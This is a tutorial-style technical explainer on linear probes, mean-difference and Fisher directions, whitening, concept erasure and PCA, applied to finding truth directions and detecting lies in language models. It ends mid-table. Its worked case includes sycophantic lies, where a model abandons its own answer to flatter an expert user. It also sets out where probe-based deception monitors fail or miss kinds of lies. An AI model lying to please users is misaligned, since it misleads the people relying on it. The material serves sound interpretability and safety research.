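# Linear probes, mean-difference directions and concept erasure for separating domain-general from domain-specific structure

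## The problem and the terms it needs

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to predict some property of the input. Truth is the property they have studied most. A researcher gives a language model a sentence such as "The city of Hanoi is in Poland" and records the numbers it computes. The probe turns them into a single score, which should be high for true sentences and low for false ones. A probe that works on one subject does not show whether the network represents truth in one way across all subjects, in a separate way for each, or in some mixture of the two.

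A probe that separates true from false statements about geography may be detecting truth, or it may be detecting something that merely correlates with truth in sentences about cities. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built a set of such statements from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", and an arithmetic set from the template "x is larger than y". If the geography probe detects truth, it will also work on arithmetic statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Marks and Tegmark suggest that it could instead detect "close association", the sense in which Beijing and China belong together. Such a probe would be of little use with numbers, and it would misclassify "Beijing is not in China" as true.

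Flattery is a harder case. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked a model multiple-choice science questions with no further context and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again, adding a short biography of the user, an expert who states a preferred answer. If the model switches from its original answer to the user's, the response counts as a sycophantic lie. If the user prefers the model's original answer and the model repeats it, the response counts as honest.

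"True" means slightly different things in these cases. The geography label depends on facts about the world, while the flattery label depends on whether the model departs from its own earlier answer, so a flattering answer can count as a lie even if it is correct. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that fits the flattery case: a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie.

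This matters mainly for lie detection. A linear probe needs only one dot product per response, as Al Zami and colleagues note, and it might catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text. But a detector trained on some kinds of lie may miss others. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) advise organisations to decide which deceptions worry them and match probes to those. Ying and colleagues advise training on data as diverse as possible, but warn that coverage is never guaranteed. Diverse data protects against an unforeseen kind of lie only if that kind shares something with the lies in the training set, and researchers still dispute whether a universal truth direction exists.

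### Activations, directions and scores

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token. An *activation* is that list at one layer, for one token or averaged over several. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the Meta model Ying and colleagues mainly used, the list has 8,192 entries. The researcher has to choose which layer and tokens to use. Marks and Tegmark used the activation at the statement's final punctuation mark, while Ying and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the model's response and chose layer 33.

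A *direction* is a vector with as many entries as the activation. An activation's *score* along a direction is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If activations had two entries instead of 8,192, the activation (5, 4) would have the score 5 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 22 along the direction (2, 3). A linear probe consists of a direction and a threshold, and predicts "true" for every score above the threshold.

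Eight invented activations illustrate the other quantities. The true statements have activations (5, 4), (5, 2), (−1, 4) and (−1, 2), and the false ones have (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The *class mean* is the average activation of a class, here (2, 3) for true and (0, 0) for false. Subtracting the false mean from the true mean gives the *mean difference*, δ = (2, 3), which is the simplest candidate for a truth direction. The true statements score 22, 16, 10 and 4 along δ, and the false ones score 9, 3, −3 and −9.

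The *AUROC* measures how well a direction separates true from false examples without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random true example scores above a random false one. The eight activations make sixteen true–false pairs, and the true example scores higher in all but one (4 against 9), so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the direction carries information about the label but with the sign reversed, and Al Zami and colleagues say that such a detector *inverts*. A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold. If every score in a new domain were 50 points higher, the AUROC would not change, but the old threshold would label every lie as true.

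### Spread and whitening

In the example, the activations vary much more along the first coordinate than along the second. *Variance* measures how widely one coordinate scatters around its mean, and *covariance* measures how much two coordinates vary together. A covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances off it. We compute the *within-class covariance* Σ_W by subtracting from each activation the mean of its class, multiplying the resulting vector by its transpose, and averaging over the data. Here the first coordinate always differs from its class mean by 3 and the second by 1, in every combination of signs, so Σ_W has the rows (9, 0) and (0, 1).

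The covariance of all the data, Σ without a subscript, uses the overall mean instead, so it also includes the difference between the class means. For two classes of equal size, Σ = Σ_W + ¼δδᵀ, which gives the rows (10, 1.5) and (1.5, 3.25). The two matrices are easy to confuse, and methods differ in which one they need.

*Whitening* transforms activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It multiplies each activation by a matrix W chosen so that WΣWᵀ is the identity matrix, or WΣ_WWᵀ when whitening by the within-class covariance. In the example, whitening by Σ_W divides the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The mean difference changes from (2, 3) to (0.67, 3), so nearly all of the gap, relative to the spread, lies in the second coordinate. Unlike δ, the second coordinate alone ranks all sixteen pairs correctly.

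### Subspaces and projections

A concept may need more than one direction. A *subspace* is the set of all points reachable by scaling and adding a few basis vectors. One vector gives a line through the origin, and two that do not lie on the same line give a plane. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) define a concept subspace as any subspace proposed for a concept, and they evaluate it by measuring retention and leakage. *Retention* is how accurately a classifier can predict the concept from the part of the activations inside the subspace, and *leakage* is how accurately it can do so from the part outside. If both are high, the network encodes the concept redundantly, so the proposed subspace cannot be called *the* subspace for that concept. Naowarat and colleagues also ask whether the subspace is mixed up with another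 concept. For example, a classifier should ideally be unable to predict a person's profession from the gender subspace in a model's representations of short biographies.

An *orthogonal projection* onto a subspace replaces an activation with the nearest point in that subspace. For a single direction u of length 1, the projection of h is (u·h)u, and removing it leaves h − (u·h)u. For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the score u·h is 2, the projection is (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6), whose score along u is zero. Projecting a second time changes nothing. This property, written P² = P for a projection matrix P, defines projections in general. An *oblique* projection also has this property, but it moves an activation to the subspace along a line that is not at right angles to it. LEACE, a formula for erasing a concept while changing the activations as little as possible,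 generally produces an oblique projection.

The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. For an 8,192-entry activation, a projection that keeps one direction has rank 1, and a projection that deletes one direction has rank 8,191. After a single deletion, the concept might therefore survive in the 8,191 directions that remain.

### Domain-general, intermediate and domain-specific directions

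A *domain* is a kind of input on which researchers study a concept, such as geography statements or answers to a flattered user. A direction is *domain-general* if its score separates the concept's classes, with the same sign, in every domain under study. It is *domain-specific* if it does so in one domain and stays near chance in the others. *Intermediate* directions work in several domains but not all. Ying and colleagues propose that all three kinds exist in the same network. These terms are relative to the list of domains studied, so a direction that is general over five domains may fail on a sixth.

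In the invented example below, an activation has three uncorrelated coordinates, each with a spread of 1. Each entry is the mean of the true (or honest) class minus the mean of the false one.

| Domain | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Flattery | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Coordinate 1 is domain-general, coordinate 2 is intermediate, and coordinate 3 is specific to flattery. A researcher who has only geography data will not isolate any of them, because the mean difference for geography is (1, 3, 0), which mixes the general and intermediate coordinates. Along this direction, the two geography classes are 3.2 standard deviations apart, the arithmetic classes 2.2, and the flattery classes only 0.3. For normally distributed data, a separation of 0.3 gives an AUROC of about 0.59. Coordinate 1 helps separate the classes in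 both geography and flattery, but someone who saw only this AUROC might conclude that the two domains share nothing.

The opposite mistake is also possible. The direction (0, 1, 1) is domain-general by the definition above, because it separates the classes in every domain. Yet it ignores the one coordinate that all three domains share and instead adds an intermediate direction to a specific one. So if a joint probe, trained on several domains together, succeeds on all of them, then some direction works in all of them, but the network may still have no common representation of truth. Ying and colleagues raise the possibility that universal directions are superpositions of domain-specific ones.

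### Concept labels and domain labels

Each input in these studies has two labels. The *concept label* is what the probe predicts, such as true or false. The *domain label* records where the input comes from, such as geography or arithmetic. Whether the domain label can be decoded from activations is a separate question from whether the network encodes the concept label the same way in each domain, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other.

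In a simple example, false and true geography statements lie at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and false and true arithmetic statements lie at (0, 3) and (2, 3). The second coordinate identifies the domain, but the step from false to true is the same in both domains, so a probe trained on one works perfectly on the other. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, use a similar arrangement, a square, to explain their measurements of brain activity. Its four points are the combinations of two shapes and two colours, and a decoder trained to tell circles from triangles on red figures also works on blue ones. If the four points lie at random positions instead, a decoder can still learn to tell the shapes apart within each colour, but one trained on red figures fails on blue ones.

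Language identity is a real example. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) describes the translation model NLLB-200 as placing words from different languages on a shared conceptual structure, with a vector for the language added on top. *Respecting Domain Relations* (2020) draws the same distinction for classifiers trained to work on unseen domains. It argues that requiring identical representations in every domain is too strict, because classification only needs a decision rule that gives the right labels in each.

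Now suppose true geography statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while true arithmetic statements are at (−1, 0) and false ones at (1, 0). Both domains occupy the same two points, so if each has equal numbers of true and false statements, no classifier can recover the domain label. But the two domains encode truth in opposite directions, so a perfect geography probe has an AUROC of 0 on arithmetic.

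A network may also make no use of a label that a probe can read from its representation. Sevetlidis (2026) shows this with a short construction in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*. A network computes a representation h(x) and then an output c(h(x)). The construction appends an extra quantity q(x) to the representation, and the output stage ignores it, so every prediction stays the same. If q(x) is the domain label, a probe can read the domain perfectly even though the network doesn't use it. The same argument applies to a truth label.

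### Transfer, erasure and intervention

Researchers have three main ways of testing how a network shares a concept between domains. In a *transfer* test, they fit a direction in one domain and measure how well it separates the classes in another. In an *erasure* test, they edit the activations so that no linear classifier can predict the concept label in a chosen domain better than a constant guess, then train new probes to see where the concept is still readable. LEACE makes this edit in one step, while INLP repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. In an *intervention*, they change activations while the model runs, for example by adding a direction (*steering*), to see whether the output changes.

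These tests can disagree even when done correctly. Suppose truth shifts geography activations by (3, 0) and arithmetic activations by (3, 3), again with a spread of 1 and no correlation. The geography direction transfers very well to arithmetic, which suggests that truth is represented the same way in both domains. If we erase that direction, a new probe can still predict arithmetic truth from the second coordinate, which suggests a separate representation. Both conclusions are right, because truth shifts arithmetic activations along the shared direction and along another specific to arithmetic. An intervention could contradict either result, because a direction that transfers everywhere might be like Sevetlidis's appended coordinate, in which case steering along it would not change the model's answers.

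## Preparing the data and fitting a direction

Transfer, erasure and steering all start from a fitted direction. The fit uses whatever separates the two classes in the training data, so accidental differences between the true and false examples also affect the direction. Much of the work of isolating a concept is therefore in preparing the data.

### Removing accidental differences

True and false labels need to be balanced within every domain, not just overall. Suppose a dataset pools equal numbers of geography and arithmetic statements, but 80% of the geography statements are true and only 20% of the arithmetic ones are. Geography then supplies 80% of the true examples and 20% of the false ones. The pooled mean difference equals the shift from false to true plus 0.6 times the vector from the mean of the arithmetic statements to the mean of the geography statements, so the probe partly detects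 the subject. With equal numbers of true and false statements in each domain, the second term is zero.

Within a domain, matched pairs also cancel topic and sentence length out of the mean difference. For example, a dataset that includes "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes" would always include "Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes" too.

Matching does not remove every confound, and the most obvious one left is the likelihood of the text. Marks and Tegmark compared the truth of their statements with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about the meanings of Spanish words, so a probe trained on either set might detect likely text instead of truth. Negating the statements reversed the correlation, to −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words. For example, the model's most probable country after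 "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false.

Mixing affirmative and negated statements can therefore cancel the confound. We can give each statement two coordinates, one for truth and one for close association, each equal to 1 or −1. True affirmative statements lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), so δ = (2, 2), and we can't distinguish truth from association using these data. True negated statements ("Beijing is not in Poland") lie at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1), so δ = (2, −2). In an equal mixture of the two, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so δ = (2, 0), which has no association component.

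When Marks and Tegmark wrote in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann had just pointed out that an earlier truth probe failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark responded by using simple, uncontroversial statements and their negations. They also built a dataset of texts that state no facts, each ending in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. A probe trained on this dataset can only learn likelihood, so its score on the truth datasets measures how well likelihood alone separates true statements from false ones.

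### The datasets of the main worked case

Ying and colleagues needed domains that differ in the kind of truth involved, and ended up with seven sets.

| Set | True or honest example | False or dishonest example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
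| Fictional | Captain America is Steve Rogers | Captain America is Tony Stark |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on an act | An incorrect verdict on the same kind of act |
| Flattery | The model repeats its own answer, which the user also prefers | The model switches to the answer the user prefers |
| Expectation-inverted | A false statement from a model told to play a dishonest person | A true statement from a model told the same |

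For the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional sets, they asked Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, for 300 to 600 true claims of each kind. They then had it write false versions by inserting "not", swapping a key term for its opposite, changing a quantity, or substituting wrong information. After they filtered the claims by hand, each set had about 600 true and 600 false claims. The ethical set consists of 4,000 short descriptions of everyday behaviour from ETHICS, an existing collection.

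The variety of negations matters because a probe trained on pairs that differ only in the word "not" would learn to detect "not". This variety probably doesn't remove the problem, because every false claim started as a true one. "Not" therefore still occurs mostly in the false claims, which are presumably also less likely as text. Marks and Tegmark addressed this by including true sentences with "not" in their datasets. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that model-written data may carry spurious features, but their true and false statements overlap heavily along the directions in which the activations vary most, so the two sets don't differ in some crude way.

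The ethical set also has a different format. In the other four truth sets, the user asks for a fact and the claim is the model's reply. In the ethical set, the user describes an act and the reply is either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". Since the researchers average activations over the reply, the ethical activations come from two fixed sentences and the others from hundreds of different ones. If ethical truth turned out to have its own direction, this difference in format could also explain it.

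The flattery set was harder to build because the model had to produce the lies itself. Ying and colleagues used questions from 25 science and technology subjects in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, and four invented expert users, including a Stanford physics professor. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct deferred to the expert only 8.5% of the time, and less often when it was confident or its first answer was correct. Each lie is paired with an honest response to the same question and biography, and only the user's preferred answer and the model's answer differ.

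The model agrees with the user in both halves of such a pair, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement. But the user's opinion conflicts with the model's original answer only in the dishonest half, so a probe could succeed by detecting that conflict, whatever the model goes on to say. Ruling this out would require cases labelled as honest in which the user disagrees and the model keeps its original answer.

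The expectation-inverted set is designed to separate literal truth from compliance. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and true and false statements follow. A true statement violates the user's request, so it is labeled a "lie". Every label is the opposite of what a literal truth detector would predict, so such a detector should score well below 0.5. It is debatable whether a true sentence should be called a lie because it breaks a role-play, but the set still separates the two properties.

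### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has 80 layers to choose from. One way to choose a layer and a token is *patching*, which tests how replacing an activation affects the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran it with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved all the activations. Then they reran the false version, replacing a single activation (one token at one layer) with its counterpart from the true version, and recorded how far the model's output shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

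Three groups of activations had a large effect. The first, on the city name, presumably encodes the city itself. The second, at the end of the prompt, directly encodes the answer. The third was on the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark interpreted this third group as encoding whether the whole statement is true, so they used the activations on the full stop at layer 15. Activations on the last word sometimes clustered by word, with all the statements ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false.

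Ying and colleagues chose their probe by performance instead. They first tried logistic regression on averaged activations at every fifth layer. For the five best layers, they compared logistic regression, Fisher's discriminant and the mean difference, each trained on the last token, on the average over tokens, or on all tokens separately. Finally, they tried six strengths of the penalty on large weights, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴. Logistic regression on averaged tokens at layer 33, with a penalty of 10⁻⁴, performed best.

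They ranked the candidates by how well probes trained on one truth type worked on the others, which is also one of their main reported results. Five-fold cross-validation only partly protects against the resulting bias. It fits on four fifths of the examples, tests on the remaining fifth and rotates, so no probe is ever tested on a sentence it was fitted to. But they chose the layer and method using the same domains that supply the main result, so some of the agreement between truth types at layer 33 comes from selecting a layer for agreement. This bias is probably small with so few options, but it makes the agreement look stronger than it is. For flattery, which wasn't used in the selection, the bias runs the other way, because a different layer might have worked better.

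A cleaner design uses some domains to choose the settings and others to report results, or fixes the settings in advance. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose a layer beforehand, 44% of the way through each of their three models. When they later checked ten depths, that layer was within 0.004 AUROC of the best in every model.

Related sentences also have to stay on the same side of the split between fitting and testing. Otherwise, a probe that has only learned the topic of a true claim labels a paraphrase of it correctly and its false counterpart incorrectly, and neither result measures how well the probe detects truth.

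### Three ways to fit a direction

Computing the mean difference, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, requires only the mean of the true examples, μ₁, and the mean of the false examples, μ₀. With balanced classes, a natural threshold is halfway between the average scores of the two classes. Marks and Tegmark call the resulting classifier a mass-mean probe.

Fisher's linear discriminant also takes the spread into account. It looks for the direction w that makes the gap between the class means as large as possible relative to the variation within the classes, which means maximising (w·δ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w). The solution is

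w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹δ.

We can compute the direction w by estimating Σ_W and solving the linear equations Σ_W w = δ. This is the same as whitening the activations by Σ_W and taking the mean difference of the whitened activations.

Logistic regression has no such formula. It models the probability that an example is true as p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With labels y = 1 for true and y = 0 for false, training minimises

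−(average of y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)) + (α/2)‖w‖²,

where α sets the penalty on large weights. One can start with w = 0 and b = 0, compute p for every example, and move w a small step against the gradient, which is the average of (p − y)h plus αw. Then one updates b in the same way and repeats until nothing changes. At the start p is ½ for every example, and with balanced classes the gradient is −δ/4. So the first step goes exactly along the mean difference, and later steps bend away from it to deal with the examples that the current direction gets wrong.

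*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) classifies the mean difference and the support vector machine, which finds the separating plane with the widest margin, as "geometry-oriented" probes, and logistic regression as "statistics-based". The distinction isn't very firm. When a plane can separate the training classes perfectly, logistic regression approaches the same direction as the support vector machine as the penalty shrinks to zero. Sadeghi and Becker also point out that logistic regression shares Fisher's direction when the classes are normally distributed with equal covariance and there is plenty of data.

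A two-coordinate example shows how the directions can differ. Let Σ_W have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 4), and let δ = (2, 2). The classes are equally far apart in both coordinates, but the second is twice as spread out. Assume that both classes are normally distributed with this covariance. Along any direction w, the gap between the class means in units of standard deviation is

s = w·δ / √(wᵀΣ_W w),

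and the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 is there because the AUROC compares two random scores, and their difference has twice the variance of either one.

The mean difference points along (1, 1). Its gap is 4/√5 ≈ 1.79, which gives an AUROC of about 0.90. Fisher's direction is Σ_W⁻¹δ = (2, 0.5), which points along (4, 1). Its gap is 10/√20 ≈ 2.24, which gives an AUROC of about 0.94. The first coordinate alone has an AUROC of 0.92. The mean difference does worse than that here because it gives the noisy second coordinate as much weight as the clean first one.

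### When dimensions outnumber examples

Fisher's formula can't be used unchanged on real activations. When Ying and colleagues fit a probe on four fifths of a 1,200-claim set, they have 960 examples with 8,192 entries each. The deviations of those examples from their two class means span at most 958 dimensions. In the remaining 7,234 or more, the estimated Σ_W shows no variation, so it has no inverse. The activations do vary there, but the sample is too small to show it, and a formula that divides by the variance would put enormous weight on those dimensions.

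The usual fix adds a constant λ to every variance:

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ,

where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ swamps Σ_W and returns the mean difference. As λ shrinks towards zero, the formula approaches Fisher's direction if Σ_W has an inverse. If it doesn't, Sadeghi and Becker show that the limit is the part of δ lying entirely outside the dimensions in which the training examples vary. They express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-coordinate example τ is 2.5, and setting λ = τ gives a direction along (13, 7) with an AUROC of about 0.93, between the two extremes.

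Their experiments show how much this matters on real data. They tried 13 values of λ from τ/1000 to 1000τ, plus the pure mean difference, on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They probed each model for truthfulness, using TruthfulQA answers, and for sentiment, using Yelp reviews. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes lay near λ = τ and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best numerical value of λ for one model can't be reused for another, since τ was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma.

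Logistic regression needs its penalty for a similar reason. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Once it separates the classes, doubling w raises the probability of every correct label, so without a penalty the weights grow without bound. A heavy penalty keeps the weights so small that every p stays near ½, and the solution is then close to δ/(4α), which is again a multiple of the mean difference. So α plays much the same role as λ, except that a light penalty leads to the widest-margin direction rather than Fisher's.

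Ying and colleagues chose a light penalty, which can affect the conclusions. They report that chat training moves flattery away from the other kinds of truth, but in the Qwen models this shift appears with a penalty of 1 and not with 10⁻⁴. Findings like this should be reported at several penalties.

### Why the better classifier may be the worse description

Fisher's direction (4, 1) classifies better than (1, 1) in the example above, but the concept moves activations along (1, 1). Someone who read the weights as a description of the concept would conclude that truth mostly affects the first coordinate, when it shifts both coordinates by the same amount. The weights reflect how useful each coordinate is for classification.

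The difference can be more extreme. Suppose δ = (1, 0), both coordinates have variance 1, and their within-class correlation is 0.8. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so on its own it carries no information about the concept. Fisher's direction is still (5, −4), because the second coordinate shares much of the first's noise and subtracting it removes some of that noise. This raises the AUROC from 0.76 along δ to 0.88. The concept has no effect on the second coordinate, so the large negative weight doesn't mean that the concept lowers it.

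This can distort a comparison between domains. Suppose a second domain has the same δ but a correlation of −0.8. Fisher's direction there is (5, 4), and its cosine with the first domain's direction is only 0.22. (The *cosine* is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.) The first domain's probe gets an AUROC of 0.66 in the second domain, worse than the 0.76 of the plain mean difference. Truth shifts the activations identically in both domains, and only the background noise differs. Marks and Tegmark recommend the covariance correction only for data from the same distribution as the training set, and this example is a good reason for that restriction.

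Multiplying a probe's direction by the covariance of all the data recovers a description from the weights. Sadeghi and Becker, following earlier work in neuroimaging, call the result the probe's activation pattern. For Fisher's direction, this pattern is always proportional to δ. In the (4, 1) example, Σ = Σ_W + ¼δδᵀ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 5), and multiplying it by (4, 1) gives (9, 9), which lies along the mean difference.

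Even so, the mean difference describes how the two sets of examples differ, which matches the concept only if the data are carefully chosen. Marks and Tegmark argued for the mean difference with a case in which truth and an unrelated feature lie along directions that aren't orthogonal. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from truth to avoid interference from the feature, while the mean difference stays aligned with truth. But this case assumes that the feature varies independently of truth. If the feature is more common among the true examples, δ contains it too, as happened with close association in the affirmative sentences.

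### How closely the methods agree

The choice between logistic regression and the mean difference sometimes hardly matters. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) fitted directions for compassion and honesty in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. For each concept, the model wrote contrasting responses to 50 training scenarios, following instructions such as to report a mistake truthfully or to deflect. They then compared the two methods at every layer.

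| Concept | Mean cosine, Llama-3.3-70B | Mean cosine, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.80 |

A cosine of 0.99 is an angle of about 8 degrees, and 0.80 is about 37 degrees. Herbster and colleagues attribute the exception to greater overlap between Qwen's honest and dishonest activations, which causes logistic regression to rotate its boundary to classify the difficult examples. Compassionate and dismissive responses form clusters so far apart that rotating the boundary would help little.

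Sadeghi and Becker found much less agreement, with cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 between their best-classifying directions and the mean difference. Those values are still far above chance, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to zero. The wider gap isn't surprising, because their method corrects explicitly for covariance and their examples are answers and reviews that people wrote, not responses to opposite instructions. I expect most truth data to look more like theirs, because a false answer in TruthfulQA differs from a true one far less than a cold reply differs from a kind one.

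Prompt wording can also change a mean-difference direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared seven types of training prompt across 36 behaviour datasets. Different prompt types gave vectors with distinct directions for the same behaviour, but the vectors were similarly effective at changing the model's behaviour. A low cosine between the directions for two domains therefore means little unless it is compared with the cosine between directions fitted to different phrasings of the same domain.

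### Belrose's argument for editing along the mean difference

In a post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Nora Belrose gave a mathematical argument for using the mean difference to change a concept, which is a different task from detecting it. Suppose the model computes a concept from its activations h with a linear score β·h + a, but we don't know β. Our labels may be noisy, and the model's concept may not quite match ours. The argument assumes only that the model's score predicts our labels better than the best constant guess.

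It follows that β·δ is positive. Suppose it weren't. Then the true examples' average score would be no higher than the false examples'. The usual loss functions are convex, so replacing every score with its class average can't increase the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't increase it either, since this never lowers the true examples' score or raises the false examples'. The result is a constant guess that does at least as well as the original score, which contradicts the assumption that the score beats any constant guess.

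Adding a vector u of length 1 to an activation changes the model's score by β·u. If u points along δ, the change is positive for every β the assumption allows. If u has any component perpendicular to δ, some allowed β has a large enough opposing component to make the change arbitrarily negative. So the mean difference is the best choice of direction in the worst case.

In the two-coordinate example with δ = (2, 2), suppose the model scores truth along β = (−1, 3). This score does better than chance because β·δ = 4 is positive. Adding the mean difference direction (1, 1) raises the score by 2, as intended. Adding Fisher's direction (4, 1) lowers it by 1, making the model treat the statement as less true, even though Fisher's direction is the better detector.

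The guarantee covers only the sign of the change, not its size, since a predictor with a tiny slope can still beat a constant. It assumes that the model reads the concept linearly at that layer, and it applies only to the distribution that δ came from. If a model reads flattery along one direction and geography along another, the assumption holds for each domain's own δ, but the geography δ has no guarantee on flattery. In experiments, the directions that steer best are generally near the mean difference, though not always the mean difference itself.

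### Baselines for a successful probe

A high AUROC on held-out data shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the network computed that information or organises its inputs according to it. Two kinds of baseline help distinguish these possibilities.

A *control task*, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, keeps the inputs and replaces the labels with arbitrary ones. The labels follow a fixed rule over something that recurs, such as one random label for each word, because if each sentence had its own random label, every probe would score 50% on held-out data. In a truth study, a researcher could flip a coin for each city and train a probe to predict the result from statements about that city. A probe that predicts the coin flips well on new sentences can learn arbitrary associations from the features available to it. Its accuracy on the real labels is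 informative only to the extent that it exceeds its accuracy on the coin flips.

The other baseline is the same probe trained on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but it can still transform its input richly enough for a probe to succeed. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two numbers through a fixed random transformation, fed the result to an untrained network, and used linear regression to recover the numbers from its activations. With about 100 units, the recovery was almost perfect. Classical theory predicts this, since a linear readout can recover almost any smooth quantity from enough random features.

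At realistic sizes, training the network still makes a difference, but how much depends on how the readout is fitted. Kutluozen and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures in each of two styles, with people and animals at known positions, and passed them through DINOv3, a vision model from Meta. A linear readout recovered the positions with an R² of 0.88, explaining 88% of their variance. The same architecture with random weights reached 0.33. Both readouts used the same fixed penalty, which constrains the random network's readout more because that network's features vary less. When the penalty was chosen by cross-validation, the random network reached 0.66. The fixed penalty had therefore produced most of the apparent benefit of training, although a clear gap remained for the animals, which were smaller.

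For truth probes, the untrained network is mainly a check on the dataset. A network with random weights has no information about where Hanoi is, but its activations still depend on the words in a sentence. If a probe on those activations predicts whether new sentences are true, the labels must be predictable from the wording, for example from the word "not".

Kutluozen and colleagues also run the regression backwards, measuring how much of the variation in the activations the known quantities explain. The figure was 18% for DINOv3 and 2% for the random network, so most of the variation in the trained model has no linear relation to the positions. They conclude that high probe accuracy is not enough to call a concept one of the main axes of a representation. That conclusion is fair, but the standard is demanding for truth, because a sentence's truth value is a single bit alongside everything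 else the sentence conveys, and Ying and colleagues found it in directions of low variance. We would therefore expect a low backward score even if the network represented truth well.

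## Finding a subspace with principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find a subspace for a concept that needs more than one direction. It ranks directions by how much a set of vectors varies along them. It uses no labels, so the result depends entirely on the researcher's choice of vectors.

### The procedure

Write the n vectors as the rows of a matrix with d columns. The steps are then:

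1. Subtract the average row from every row (*centring*), and call the result X.
2. Compute the covariance Σ = XᵀX/n.
3. Find the vector u₁ of length 1 that maximises uᵀΣu, which is the variance of the scores along u. This is the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue, and the eigenvalue equals that variance.
4. Find the vector u₂ that maximises the same quantity among all vectors of length 1 perpendicular to u₁, and continue in the same way.
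5. Keep the first k vectors, called *principal components*, as the columns of a matrix U.

No other k-dimensional subspace has a smaller total squared distance to the centred rows. Software usually computes the same vectors from the singular value decomposition (SVD) of X, which avoids building the d × d covariance matrix. The SVD also works without step 1, but the components then maximise the average squared score instead of the variance.

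The eight invented activations that illustrated the AUROC have a covariance matrix with rows (10, 1.5) and (1.5, 3.25). The first component is about (0.98, 0.21), with a variance of 10.3, or 78% of the total. The second is (−0.21, 0.98), with a variance of 2.9. The AUROC for truth is 0.75 along the first component and 0.94 along the second, so keeping only the first would discard the better truth direction.

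### Why the largest components can miss the concept

For two classes of equal size, the variance along a vector u of length 1 splits into two parts:

uᵀΣu = uᵀΣ_W u + ¼(u·δ)².

The concept contributes only the variance from the gap between the classes. Suppose the classes are 2 standard deviations apart along some direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.92 for normally distributed data. If the within-class variance along that direction is 1, the gap adds another 1, for a total of 2. Any unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 1.5 has a variance of 2.25 and ranks higher. Differences in topic, sentence length and wording produce many such directions.

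This is how true and false statements in Ying and colleagues' data can be intermixed along the leading components even though probes trained on the same activations reach AUROCs above 0.95. They estimate that the activations effectively vary in fewer than 100 of their 8,192 dimensions. A PCA plot without visible clusters is therefore no evidence that a network fails to encode a concept linearly. Reducing activations to their top components before fitting a probe is also risky, though tempting when there are more dimensions than examples.

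### Four kinds of input

| Rows of the matrix | Centre them? | What the leading components describe |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Yes | Whatever varies most |
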